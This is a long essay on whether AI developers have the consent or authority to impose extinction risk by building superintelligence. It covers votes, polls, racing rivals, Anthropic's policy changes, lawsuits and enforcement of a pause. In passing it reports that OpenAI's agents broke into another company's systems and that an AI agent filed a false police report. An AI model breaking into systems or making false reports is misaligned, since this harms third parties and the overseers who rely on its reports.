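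An incredulous answer to a strange question is weak evidence of what someone would want after a month's thought. The discussion of Bostrom's paper raised several better reasons to doubt that people would agree. Kulveit pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Another reader observed that many people, religious or not, regard the pursuit of immortality as hubris, and might dislike a world transformed by superintelligence almost as much as extinction. A third noted that societies give extreme longevity no priority, which would be odd if most of their members longed for it.

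Bostrom replied to Kulveit that people already don't understand most of their devices and institutions, and that AI could explain the world to them better. He also pointed out that concern for one's family doesn't always favour waiting, since people want both their parents and their children to live. These are sensible answers that might persuade many people, but they would not persuade everyone, because part of the disagreement is about what makes a life good, and learning more about AI won't remove it.

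Hypothetical consent doesn't avoid the dilemma about vetoes. If some fully informed people would accept the gamble and others would refuse, we still have to decide whether those who would refuse can stop it. Developers who want to rely on hypothetical consent would need to show that almost nobody would refuse, or explain why a hypothetical majority, which unlike a real one has never been counted, has authority over a hypothetical minority.

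### Whether a majority may decide for everyone

In a democracy, people regularly accept decisions they voted against. A resident who opposed a new airport may have to live under the flight path, but we don't usually say that the airport violates her rights, because she took part in a fair procedure and can campaign to close it later. If superintelligence kills everyone, neither the minority nor the majority will get another vote. A patient can also withdraw her consent before an operation, and sometimes during it, but voters who change their minds may not be able to switch off a system that is smarter than they are.

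There are also limits on what a majority may do. It may not, for example, vote to test a dangerous drug on redheads. Voting for the AI gamble looks better than that, because its supporters would be risking their own lives along with everyone else's, so they have a strong reason to take the danger seriously. This is perhaps the best argument for letting a majority decide. It is weaker if the benefits go mainly to the supporters, or if the likely disaster is one that only some countries or classes would survive.

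Because the decision may be irreversible, it seems reasonable to require more than a simple majority. Many constitutions require two thirds of a legislature to approve an amendment, even though the stakes are lower. Häggström doesn't specify how large a "solid majority" would have to be. Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, as with limits on risk, but this matters less for a vote because people could agree on the threshold before knowing which side it would favour.

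A vote would also have to cover the total risk from all developers over a stated period, because the risks of successive models add up. Voters might decide whether to let developers build superintelligence once the total risk of extinction is below some figure. They would need to know that experts disagree about how large the risk is. They could still give informed consent, just as patients can consent to experimental treatments with unknown risks, as long as the doctors admit that the risks are unknown.

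Sam Altman once suggested something like a global vote. In 2016 he told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board, because if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes the remark and notes that OpenAI never did this. The company's directors, apart from Altman, are mostly current and former executives, along with a retired general and a computer scientist. Truthdig calls Altman's promise a lie. It may only have been a plan he dropped, but he evidently already understood the objection.

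### Governments, and people in other countries

Modern states rarely ask citizens to vote on individual risks. Elected governments approve nuclear power stations and send soldiers to war, and most people think governments can have the authority to do so. A developer could argue that AI is no different, because governments know about the warnings and have the power to stop the companies, but have let them continue.

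But a government authorizes a risk only if it considers the risk and decides that people should bear it, so failing to forbid it isn't enough. A town council that has never discussed the fireworks factory next to the school hasn't approved the factory. Häggström goes further and wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025 he found that we had neither. He would want this even if there were no danger of extinction, because he expects advanced AI to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, and doing this without people's democratic consent seems unjust.

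In *AGI and Democracy*, a 2024 policy brief for Harvard's Ash Center, Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of artificial general intelligence at all. They think the public may miss its chance to shape that pursuit if it doesn't act now, partly because AGI "could finish democracy once and for all". If they are right, governments can't let developers go ahead and ask voters for approval afterwards, because by then voters might have no power to refuse.

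Suppose, however, that AI dominates an American election campaign, voters study the question, Congress holds long hearings, and a large majority approves. That would authorize American companies to endanger Americans, but Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk.

Truthdig describes a hypothetical fertilizer company in Toronto whose chief executive announces that a new compound might detonate and kill everyone in North America. If the Canadian parliament approved the compound unanimously, Mexicans still would not feel that anyone had asked them. They can't vote in Canadian elections, so they can't remove members of parliament who endanger them. Bostrom observes that voters and governments care relatively little about what happens to people in other countries. He says this to defend his choice of whose interests to count, but it is also a good reason not to let one country accept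 a risk on behalf of the rest.

Governments sometimes endanger foreigners without asking them. The nuclear powers maintain arsenals that could kill hundreds of millions of people in countries that have no such weapons. AI developers might cite this as a precedent, though many people in those countries consider it wrong too. Governments usually defend nuclear deterrence as a way to prevent something worse, so the precedent at most supports AI projects that have the same kind of justification.

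Adding up national decisions wouldn't solve the problem either. More than 40 countries were due to vote in 2024, a record year for elections. Those countries held only a little over 40% of the world's population, according to the Ash Center. Other democracies vote in other years, but a large part of humanity lives under governments that have never faced a free election. It is hard to see how such a government could consent on its citizens' behalf, and almost as hard to see who else could.

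An international body would at least cover everyone, but it is hard to design one that is both representative and able to act. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, run by an Executive Council whose first two members would be the United States and China. They argue that power over the agreement should reflect geopolitical realities, and that a treaty is more flexible when few parties can change it. The two countries contain about a fifth of the world's people, and China doesn't hold competitive national elections.

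This may be enough authority for a halt, because the council would only be stopping some companies from imposing a risk. Nobody needs the whole world's consent to stop a man from playing Russian roulette on a crowd. But if the same council later decided that superintelligence was safe enough to build, it would be accepting the remaining danger on behalf of six billion people outside its member countries. Under the rights-based argument, ending the halt therefore requires much broader authority than beginning it.

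Giving every country one vote, as the United Nations General Assembly does, would distort representation in a different way, because the less populous half of the world's countries contains only a few percent of its people. A decision could instead require majorities of both countries and the world's population. That would be slow, and some people would still be put at risk against their will, but they would have been counted in the decision.

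### Children and people who do not exist yet

About three in ten people alive are under 18. If only adults vote, a two-thirds majority is less than half of the people at risk. Children also have more ordinary years to lose than adults, and they need medical breakthroughs less urgently. When Bostrom recommends early development, his analysis therefore favours the old and the sick over the young. An electorate without children will probably be more willing to accept the risk than the whole population would be.

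Parents can consent to their children's operations, but they are supposed to decide for the child's benefit, not their own. A father with cancer may accept a dangerous treatment for himself, but he may not enrol his healthy daughter in a dangerous trial in the hope of saving himself. If he votes for superintelligence, he accepts a danger for himself and also exposes his daughter to it for his own benefit. Giving parents an extra vote for each child would give families more influence, but it wouldn't ensure that parents cast those votes in their children's interest. It might be better to appoint guardians to speak only for children, as courts do when parents' and children's interests conflict.

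People who don't exist yet can't appoint representatives. Giving them representation in proportion to their numbers would be absurd, because on a conservative estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future people, they would outvote the living by more than a million to one. One participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper argues that giving each potential person significant weight turns billions of real people into a rounding error, and calls this "a ghastly moral stance".

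It seems more workable to represent future people without giving them a majority of the votes. Wales has a commissioner who reminds public bodies of the interests of future generations. A similar commissioner for all of humanity would probably argue for waiting to build superintelligence. People due to be born in 2150 would lose little if we built it in 2060 instead of 2030, but they would never be born if we built it badly and caused human extinction.

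Alternatively, the living could represent future people through their own concern for them, though participants in the same discussion disagree about how strong this concern is. One critic of Bostrom points out that governments plan decades ahead when they regulate emissions and centuries ahead when they bury nuclear waste. The critic adds that practically any politician would be appalled at the idea of humanity living out its days happily and then dying out because everyone had become infertile. Bostrom answers that governments spend far less on such things than on amenities for people alive now, and leave their successors enormous debts. He recalls that efforts to get British policymakers to consider future generations more made very limited progress.

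Even modest concern for future generations could greatly change how long people should wait to launch superintelligence. Another reader of the paper adapted Bostrom's model for a case in which superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone if developers launch it now, and each year of further safety work reduces that risk by a tenth. People who care only about their own life expectancy should wait eight months, which gives them an expected 1,120 years of life. If they are willing to give up 10% of those years for the sake of future generations, they should wait 11 years, and can still expect to live 1,008 years. If voters care about their descendants even this much, representing the living properly would also do a good deal for the unborn.

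### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, from which Scher and colleagues start, would lift the ban only if there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. In its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute complains that technology companies are proceeding without "broad public consent".

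The signatories have little else in common. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates among them and calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The letter had 71,390 signatures by July 2026.

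The more than 70,000 signatories are about one in 110,000 of the world's people, so they can't claim to speak for humanity. But if each person has a veto, a single refusal is enough. The signatories have publicly refused to let anyone build superintelligence under present conditions, so nobody can say that developers have everyone's consent or that the people who object have kept quiet.

The Statement requires both conditions, which is more than the rights-based argument requires. If superintelligence became so safe that the remaining risk was trivial, building it wouldn't violate anyone's right against risk, so developers wouldn't need permission on that ground. If people understood that superintelligence was seriously dangerous and authorized it anyway, scientists wouldn't have to agree that it was safe, just as a patient may choose an operation that often kills. One participant in the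 discussion of Bostrom's paper expects a real pause to end with a consensus either on safety or on taking the risk.

There are still good reasons to ask for both. Scientists can agree and be wrong, and a public that accepts a danger while experts are still arguing about its size may not know what it has accepted. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could put most people out of work or give its owners power over everyone else, and people may reasonably want a say in that.

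The Statement's weak point is the phrase "strong public buy-in", which doesn't specify which public, how strong the support must be, or how to measure it. A company could run a year of advertisements and then cite a favourable poll as evidence of buy-in. The vague wording probably helped to get both Bannon and the Sussexes to sign. But a government that wanted to turn the Statement into law would have to choose between a referendum, a vote in parliament and an international decision, and the signatories might not agree on which.

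### What polls can show

The best-known poll on the subject is a survey of Americans by the organizers of the Statement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, summarizes the result as 64% agreement with the Statement and 5% support for the status quo. The discussion under a forum post by plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, quotes the findings more fully, in somewhat different words. The 64% think superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, which resembles the Statement's condition about science but doesn't mention public buy-in. The 5% support a status quo of "fast, unregulated development".

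Few people would choose an option with that name. It didn't clearly describe the view of someone who wanted fast development with light regulation, so the 5% probably understates support for the companies. About 31% fall into neither group. The institute was also campaigning for a ban when it published the poll. Still, the wording can't explain all of a 64 to 5 margin, and a neutral question would be unlikely to find a majority in favour of going ahead now.

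Other surveys concern AI in general. Truthdig cites a 2026 Pew Research Center study in which half of American adults said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 10% said more excited than concerned. It also cites figures from Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers, showing that 81% of US employees had a favourable opinion of AI in 2019, and that 43% now have a positive view and 53% a negative one.

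Truthdig goes too far in inferring that the public would probably vote to end the whole project of building ever more powerful AI. People can worry about AI in daily life because of fake videos, or dislike it because their manager makes them use it, and still want it to cure cancer. Half of the people in Pew's study also did not say they were more concerned than excited. The poll on superhuman AI is more relevant, but many of its 64% may want developers to build superintelligence once someone has proved it safe, which would support a conditional pause rather than a permanent ban.

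We also can't tell from these answers how much risk people would accept. Someone who wants proof of safety might accept a one in a million chance of extinction, or 1% if the question mentioned that her mother's dementia could be cured. A useful survey would state the benefits, give several levels of risk and explain that experts disagree about which level is correct. The answers would probably still depend heavily on the wording, because hardly anyone has had to consider such a choice.

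A study by Schubert and colleagues, quoted in the discussion of Bostrom's paper, found that people did not judge human extinction "uniquely bad" when asked in the most straightforward way. They might still refuse the gamble, since a person can think extinction no worse in kind than a disaster that kills most of humanity and be horrified by both. The finding suggests that many people would oppose superintelligence because it could kill them and their families, which is the reason the rights-based argument relies on, rather than because it could end humanity's future.

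Even a perfect survey wouldn't amount to consent. Suppose a hospital finds that 90% of patients with your condition say they would agree to a certain operation. The surgeon now knows that you will probably say yes, but he still can't operate until you do. Consent is an act that releases another person from a duty, and you have to know that your answer will do this. Someone who answers a pollster's questions is only giving an opinion. She hasn't released OpenAI from any duty to her, and certainly not from its duties to the millions of people the pollster didn't call.

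A poll can't replace a vote either. In a vote, everyone entitled to take part can do so, and people know in advance when it will happen and what the result will decide. Both sides campaign beforehand, so although many voters still know very little, they have had a chance to learn about the issue.

Polls are more useful as evidence against a claim of permission. A developer who relies on hypothetical consent or says the public supports its work is predicting what people would say, and a survey can show the prediction is wrong. If 64% of Americans want proof of safety first, OpenAI and Anthropic can't plausibly claim that most of their own country supports what they are doing, let alone most of the world. If the figure fell to 10%, the companies would have a good reason to ask for permission, but the poll wouldn't remove the need to ask.

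## Who is bound when rivals would build it anyway

Suppose one AI company accepts that it has nobody's permission to endanger the world and stops development, while its rivals carry on. People are then in about as much danger as before, or more if the company that stopped was the most careful. Developers can fairly ask what the constraint is for if obeying it makes nobody safer.

### Respecting rights and minimising violations

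In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick describes two ways of taking rights seriously. You can try to minimise violations of rights, whoever commits them, which he calls a "utilitarianism of rights". Or you can treat other people's rights as limits on what you yourself may do. These approaches conflict when a vengeful mob is about to rampage through a neighbourhood and you can calm it only by punishing a man you know to be innocent. Punishing him would violate one person's rights but prevent many other violations, so the first approach requires it and the second forbids it.

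Duties of the second kind are agent-relative, because they require each agent not to do something, rather than to minimise how often anyone does it. We usually think of promises this way. A father who has promised to come to his daughter's concert shouldn't break his word so that two other fathers can keep theirs.

Nozick saw that it could look irrational to refuse to violate one person's rights when that violation would prevent several others. He answered that people are separate. When one person suffers so that others can benefit, no larger being comes out ahead, and the person who suffers has only his own life.

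### A careful developer joins the race

Suppose that several companies will build superintelligence whatever a more careful developer does, and that there is a 20% chance that theirs kills everyone. If the careful developer joins the race, it has an even chance of finishing first. Its own system would carry a 10% risk, and a safe system would prevent the others from doing any harm later. The total risk is then

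0.5 · 10% + 0.5 · 20% = 15%.

Joining lowers everyone's risk of death by five percentage points, which means 400 million fewer expected deaths in a population of eight billion. A consequentialist standard that counts only these deaths favours joining. An agent-relative constraint forbids it, because the company would create a 5% chance that its own system kills everyone. If the company abstains, its rivals create the entire 20% risk, and they are the ones who wrong us.

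The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this kind of thinking in 1973 with the story of George, a chemist with a family to support who can't find work. A laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons offers him a job. George hates such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more zeal. A consequentialist would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this ignores the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than what other people do. A researcher who worries about AI and has an offer from an AI company faces a very similar choice.

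But the developer's case is stronger than that of Nozick's mob, where an innocent man loses everything for the sake of other people. The careful developer endangers the same eight billion people who would otherwise face a 20% risk, and improves the odds for each of them by joining. Nozick bases the constraint on the idea that one person's gain can't make up for another's loss, which doesn't apply when nobody loses.

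This is probably the best argument for joining the race, and the only remaining objection is that people haven't consented to the risk. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if a worse surgeon will otherwise do it. So how strong the constraint is here depends on whether it protects people's lives or their right to decide what others do to them.

The result is also sensitive to two assumptions. The first is that a new competitor doesn't make the others hurry. If the rivals cut corners to stay ahead and the risk from their system rises from 20% to 30%, the total is back at 20% and joining hasn't reduced it. The second is that no one else would stop if the careful developer did. If its withdrawal had a one in four chance of leading to a general halt, abstaining would lower the total to 15%, the same as joining.

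A developer also has to judge that it is more careful than its rivals. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google with the technology. Some of OpenAI's staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted to put more weight on safety. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. Scher and colleagues report that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. Each decision may have looked reasonable on its own, but together they added competitors to the race.

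### Rescue, lesser evils and added risk

A developer could describe joining the race as a rescue. A firefighter who carries an unconscious woman down a ladder may drop her, but she is in greater danger if he leaves her in the burning house. We don't accuse him of imposing a risk on her, even though the fire service pays him.

But the firefighter can't ask the woman he is rescuing for consent, whereas developers can ask people, and some have already refused. He also didn't start a second fire that might put out the first. A company that worked only on making other people's systems safe would look much more like a rescuer. Anthropic would reply that it can't study the most dangerous models without building them. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic also has to sell them.

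Another defence is to admit the wrong and call it the lesser evil. On a threshold view, a constraint can be overridden once enough is at stake, and 400 million expected deaths would be enough for nearly everyone who holds such a view. Even *On extinction risk over time and AI*, a forum essay against accepting any added risk of extinction, makes exceptions if AI lowers the overall risk by reducing other dangers, such as nuclear war, or if the alternative is worse than extinction, such as a permanent global tyranny. The essay describes the idea that China would otherwise use AI to take over the world as common in American AI companies.

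A story from Williams partly supports this defence. Soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim, a visitor, shoots one. Williams thought that Jim probably should. But Jim has no other way to save anyone, and the villagers are begging him to accept. The world's people are not begging the careful developer to join. If they were, it would have something close to authorization. The developer also has other options, such as publishing its evidence of danger, pressing governments to act, or offering to stop if its rivals do.

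In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) makes this demand in a form developers should find hard to reject. He doesn't claim to know whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who takes on this responsibility has an even greater one to do everything possible to "*change the circumstances*". Developers who defend their work as the lesser evil are being honest only if they are also trying to escape that choice.

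The boldest defence is that the careful developer imposes no risk at all. Imposing a risk on people means raising their chance of harm, and the developer lowers that chance from 20% to 15% by joining the race. Premise 1, taken literally, then doesn't apply.

The trouble is that this compares the developer's act with what its rivals would have done. If I shoot a man a second before another gunman would have, I have hardly changed his chance of dying, but I have killed him. And if ten equally careless companies are racing, each can truthfully say that its own departure would make no difference. By that reasoning, nobody is endangering us, even though we face a 20% risk of extinction. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. The AI companies together create the whole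 risk, which would be zero if they all stopped. The careful developer belongs to that group too, since its own system would still carry a 10% risk if only the others stopped. Its remaining defence is that it improves a bad situation, which is the lesser-evil argument again.

### How the companies defend themselves

Anthropic has explained its reasons in the most detail. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. He wants a middle way, which he calls a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can be careful and still succeed commercially, so that its rivals have to compete on safety. In the example above, joining would then also make the rivals' systems safer. If their risk fell from 20% to 16%, the total would be 13%.

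In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei objects to thinking of AI as "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He is surely right, but this doesn't excuse a developer from the constraint, because someone who can choose how large a risk to impose is more clearly responsible for it than someone who can't.

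In the Responsible Scaling Policy it first published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if its models became dangerous before its safeguards were ready, whatever other companies did. This looked like one of Nozick's limits, but in February 2026 Anthropic gave up the unilateral commitment and moved from obeying a rule to trying to minimise the total danger. It reasoned that if careful developers pause while others go ahead, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

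One can defend the change as honest, since a promise that a company would break under pressure protects nobody. But Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. She also thinks its policies always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that current models do.

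Anthropic says it would welcome a pause that others joined. In June 2026 its research institute wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". According to a summary by Fudan University, the company thought a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less than a joint one. Felstead (2026) warns on the legal site Lawfare that American antitrust law might prevent competitors from agreeing to a joint pause.

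Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down a little on its own. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

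Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise is surprising because he doesn't mention rivals. If Anthropic aimed only to minimise total risk, it should keep going even after it lost faith in building AI safely, as long as its own system was less dangerous than the one that would replace it. Amodei seems to accept that at some point a company must refuse to do something even if others will do it. However, he doesn't specify what evidence would change his mind, and Anthropic itself would decide whether that evidence was sufficient.

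Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes this passage and disagrees with it. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. An absolute constraint would not permit resuming, so someone who accepts one can agree with nearly all of Lifland's recommendations for now and still disagree with him later.

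In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any other safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. If every company had made and kept such a promise, there would be far less of a race. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, Altman said that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also quotes Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI and thinks that survival depends on coordinating to slow down.

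Gao signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories, who include senior executives, ask the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. The request is to their credit, but it also weakens the claim that nobody can do anything about the race, since many of the people running it say they want help to slow it down.

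### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control, while racing to build such AI first. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its interests. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company" and reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

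Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that more than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week. They include Soares, several leaders of groups that campaign for a pause, and moral philosophers such as Jeff McMahan and R. Jay Wallace. But Constantin (2026) points out in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Guillaume Verdon also signed. Verdon, who uses the name Beff Jezos, is a leading figure in a movement to develop AI faster. The statement doesn't call for a pause or mention consent, and its supporters could hardly have agreed on either.

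Parts of the criticism are unfair. Anthropic published its new policy and the reasons for it, so "quietly" is hard to defend. A company that never warned anyone about extinction would escape a charge of hypocrisy, although it might endanger people more. Amodei can also point out that whenever Anthropic supports regulation, people accuse it of doing so for its own benefit. If the argument about the careful developer is sound, a company can consistently warn about a race and take part in it.

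A better point, raised by the phrase about the greater good, is that someone who believes the world is safer if he wins has a reason to want money, customers and political influence. Everyone else has to trust his estimate that his 15% risk is really lower than his rivals' 20%, which nobody outside the company can check. An agent-relative rule has the practical advantage that a developer can't get around it by trusting itself more than its competitors.

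### What states owe under the right to life

Human-rights treaties bind states, and a state can't excuse itself by saying that a private company created the danger. The right to life in both the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights requires states not to kill people arbitrarily and to take reasonable steps against threats to life that they know or ought to know about.

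In 1993, methane exploded at a rubbish tip on the edge of Istanbul and the waste engulfed nearby homes, killing 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2004 that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act. In 2025 it reached the same conclusion about Italy, which had not dealt properly with decades of illegal dumping and burning of waste near Naples, and held that scientific uncertainty about how the pollution affected particular residents didn't excuse the government.

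*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by three law professors in Hong Kong, extends this reasoning to AI. It relies on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. The paper argues that this has become a general principle of international law. Together with the right to life, it would then oblige states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even though experts disagree about how large that risk is. The paper finds that existing rules don't do this. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, bans some unacceptable uses of AI but doesn't directly address extinction.

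This is a plausible reading of where the law might go, but lawyers still dispute the status and content of the precautionary principle. A duty to reduce a risk would not necessarily require a pause, because a government could choose compulsory testing and call that reasonable. The law is also weakest in China and the United States, where it matters most. China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it. The United States has ratified it, but with a declaration that stops people from relying on it directly in American courts.

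Governments, like companies, may argue that acting alone would be pointless. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a similar excuse in 2024, when a group of older Swiss women complained about their country's climate policy. Switzerland's emissions are a tiny share of the world's, but the court held that each state is responsible for its own share regardless of what other states do, which makes the duty agent-relative. It decided the case under the right to private and family life, not the right to life, though it drew on similar principles. A government could reply that cutting Swiss emissions slightly reduces climate change, whereas stopping the most careful AI developers might increase the risk from AI.

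### The suits against the Large Hadron Collider

Courts have already heard complaints about people risking the Earth's destruction without permission. In 2008 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was preparing to start the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Critics feared that it would create microscopic black holes or exotic particles that could consume the planet.

Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US Department of Energy and others in Hawaii over the Large Hadron Collider. They claimed that the government had broken environmental law by helping to pay for the collider without a proper assessment of the danger, and they wanted the court to stop the project until that assessment was done. The judge dismissed the case in September 2008 because the law applied only to major federal actions, and the United States had provided less than a tenth of the cost and didn't control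 the machine. She acknowledged that the debate concerned more than just physicists, but didn't think Congress had meant the law to let federal courts settle it.

An appeals court agreed in 2010 that the case should fail, but its reason was lack of standing. A plaintiff in federal court must show an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The court held that speculative fear of future harm isn't such an injury. Even if it were, ordering American officials to write an assessment wouldn't stop a European laboratory.

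In Germany, a woman relied on the state's duty to protect life when she asked the Federal Constitutional Court to make the government use its influence at CERN against the experiments. The court refused to hear her complaint in February 2010 because she had not given a coherent account of how the damage could come about. It said that general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough, because otherwise anyone could block any research by inventing a suitable warning. The judges added that a complainant must show an at least conceivable connection between the experiment and the disaster, even when the feared disaster is the destruction of the Earth.

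A third group, led by the German chemist Otto Rössler, went to the European Court of Human Rights in August 2008. It argued that CERN's member states were violating the rights to life and to private and family life. Within days the court refused to order an emergency halt. The court doesn't normally give reasons for such refusals, and in making this one it didn't decide whether the states had a duty to protect people from the collider.

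The plaintiffs in these cases lost because they had sued people who didn't control the collider, or because they couldn't show a credible danger. None of the courts ruled that governments may risk everyone's lives if the science is promising enough. Opponents of AI have a better case on both points. American courts can reach the main American developers, and a plaintiff can quote the developers' own estimates of catastrophe, whereas CERN's physicists insisted there was no danger.

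In November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They quote the companies' leaders on the end of the world, but begin with harm that has already happened, such as the July break-in and a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. This order is sensible because a judge may still find extinction speculative. The groups must also show that they lost money or property, as the law requires of private plaintiffs. This is an odd way to raise a complaint about everyone's right to life, but more direct ways have not worked so far.

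### Whether enforcing a pause also endangers people

A state that wants to stop AI development everywhere has to deal with people who refuse, and threatening, spying on or bombing them may expose others to risks they never accepted either. By Nozick's distinction, a government that kills bystanders to prevent a greater violation of rights is also minimising violations. The rights-based argument can't allow governments to do that while forbidding it to Anthropic.

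Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of pause, and the problem of rivals differs greatly between them. First, a leading developer can use up its lead on extra safety work. This needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up, which at present would take only a few months. Second, a government can impose a moratorium on companies in its own country. Third, states can agree on an international prohibition, which can last longest and needs the most enforcement.

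Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could backfire. Work might continue in secret, or move to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. An exemption for national security could push AI into the military, with less openness and more interest in destructive uses. Countries might accuse one another of cheating and come into conflict. The authorities that enforce the pause could be the start of a totalitarian state. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, making progress explosive when it ended. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and he notes that a late, short pause avoids much of it.

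A pause needs less enforcement if states would want to keep it anyway. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two rival states that can either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause for maximum safety. In their model, a catastrophe can be worse than losing the race.

A simplified version shows why that matters. Count a safe victory as 1, a safe defeat as 0 and a catastrophe as −C, and suppose the two states are evenly matched. If both pause, each eventually has an even chance of a safe victory, worth 0.5. If one of them breaks the pause, it is sure to finish first, and its prospects are worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Keeping the pause is better if

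0.5 > 0.85 − 0.15C,

which is true when C is greater than about 2.3. A government only has to think that human extinction is more than 2.3 times as bad as winning is good.

But if the other state races anyway, a state that pauses gets −0.15C and one that races too gets 0.425 − 0.15C, so it should race. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on whether each state believes the other will keep its word. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust", and in it inspections would do more good than threats. They also describe worse situations, in which leaders fear catastrophe less or a state that has fallen behind sees a chance to overtake. They think conditions for a moratorium are still limited but improving as governments take the danger more seriously.

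The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted relies mainly on inspections. It would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips, partly by tracking power consumption. The treaty would also forbid some research on algorithms, and inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers.

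The proposal's drafters acknowledge that it would give up useful AI, surrender America's lead, risk leaking secrets during inspections and open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the present course does. At first the surveillance would affect companies and specialists far more than ordinary people, because few ordinary people own half a million dollars' worth of chips. That could change as algorithms improve and smaller computers become dangerous. Bostrom mentions the extreme case in which superintelligence can run on consumer hardware. If a pause lasted until then, continuing it would require surveillance of everyone.

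Force is the harder problem. The draft provides for sanctions against countries that refuse to cooperate, and for disrupting superintelligence development if necessary. Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly in *Time* magazine in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent an AI catastrophe.

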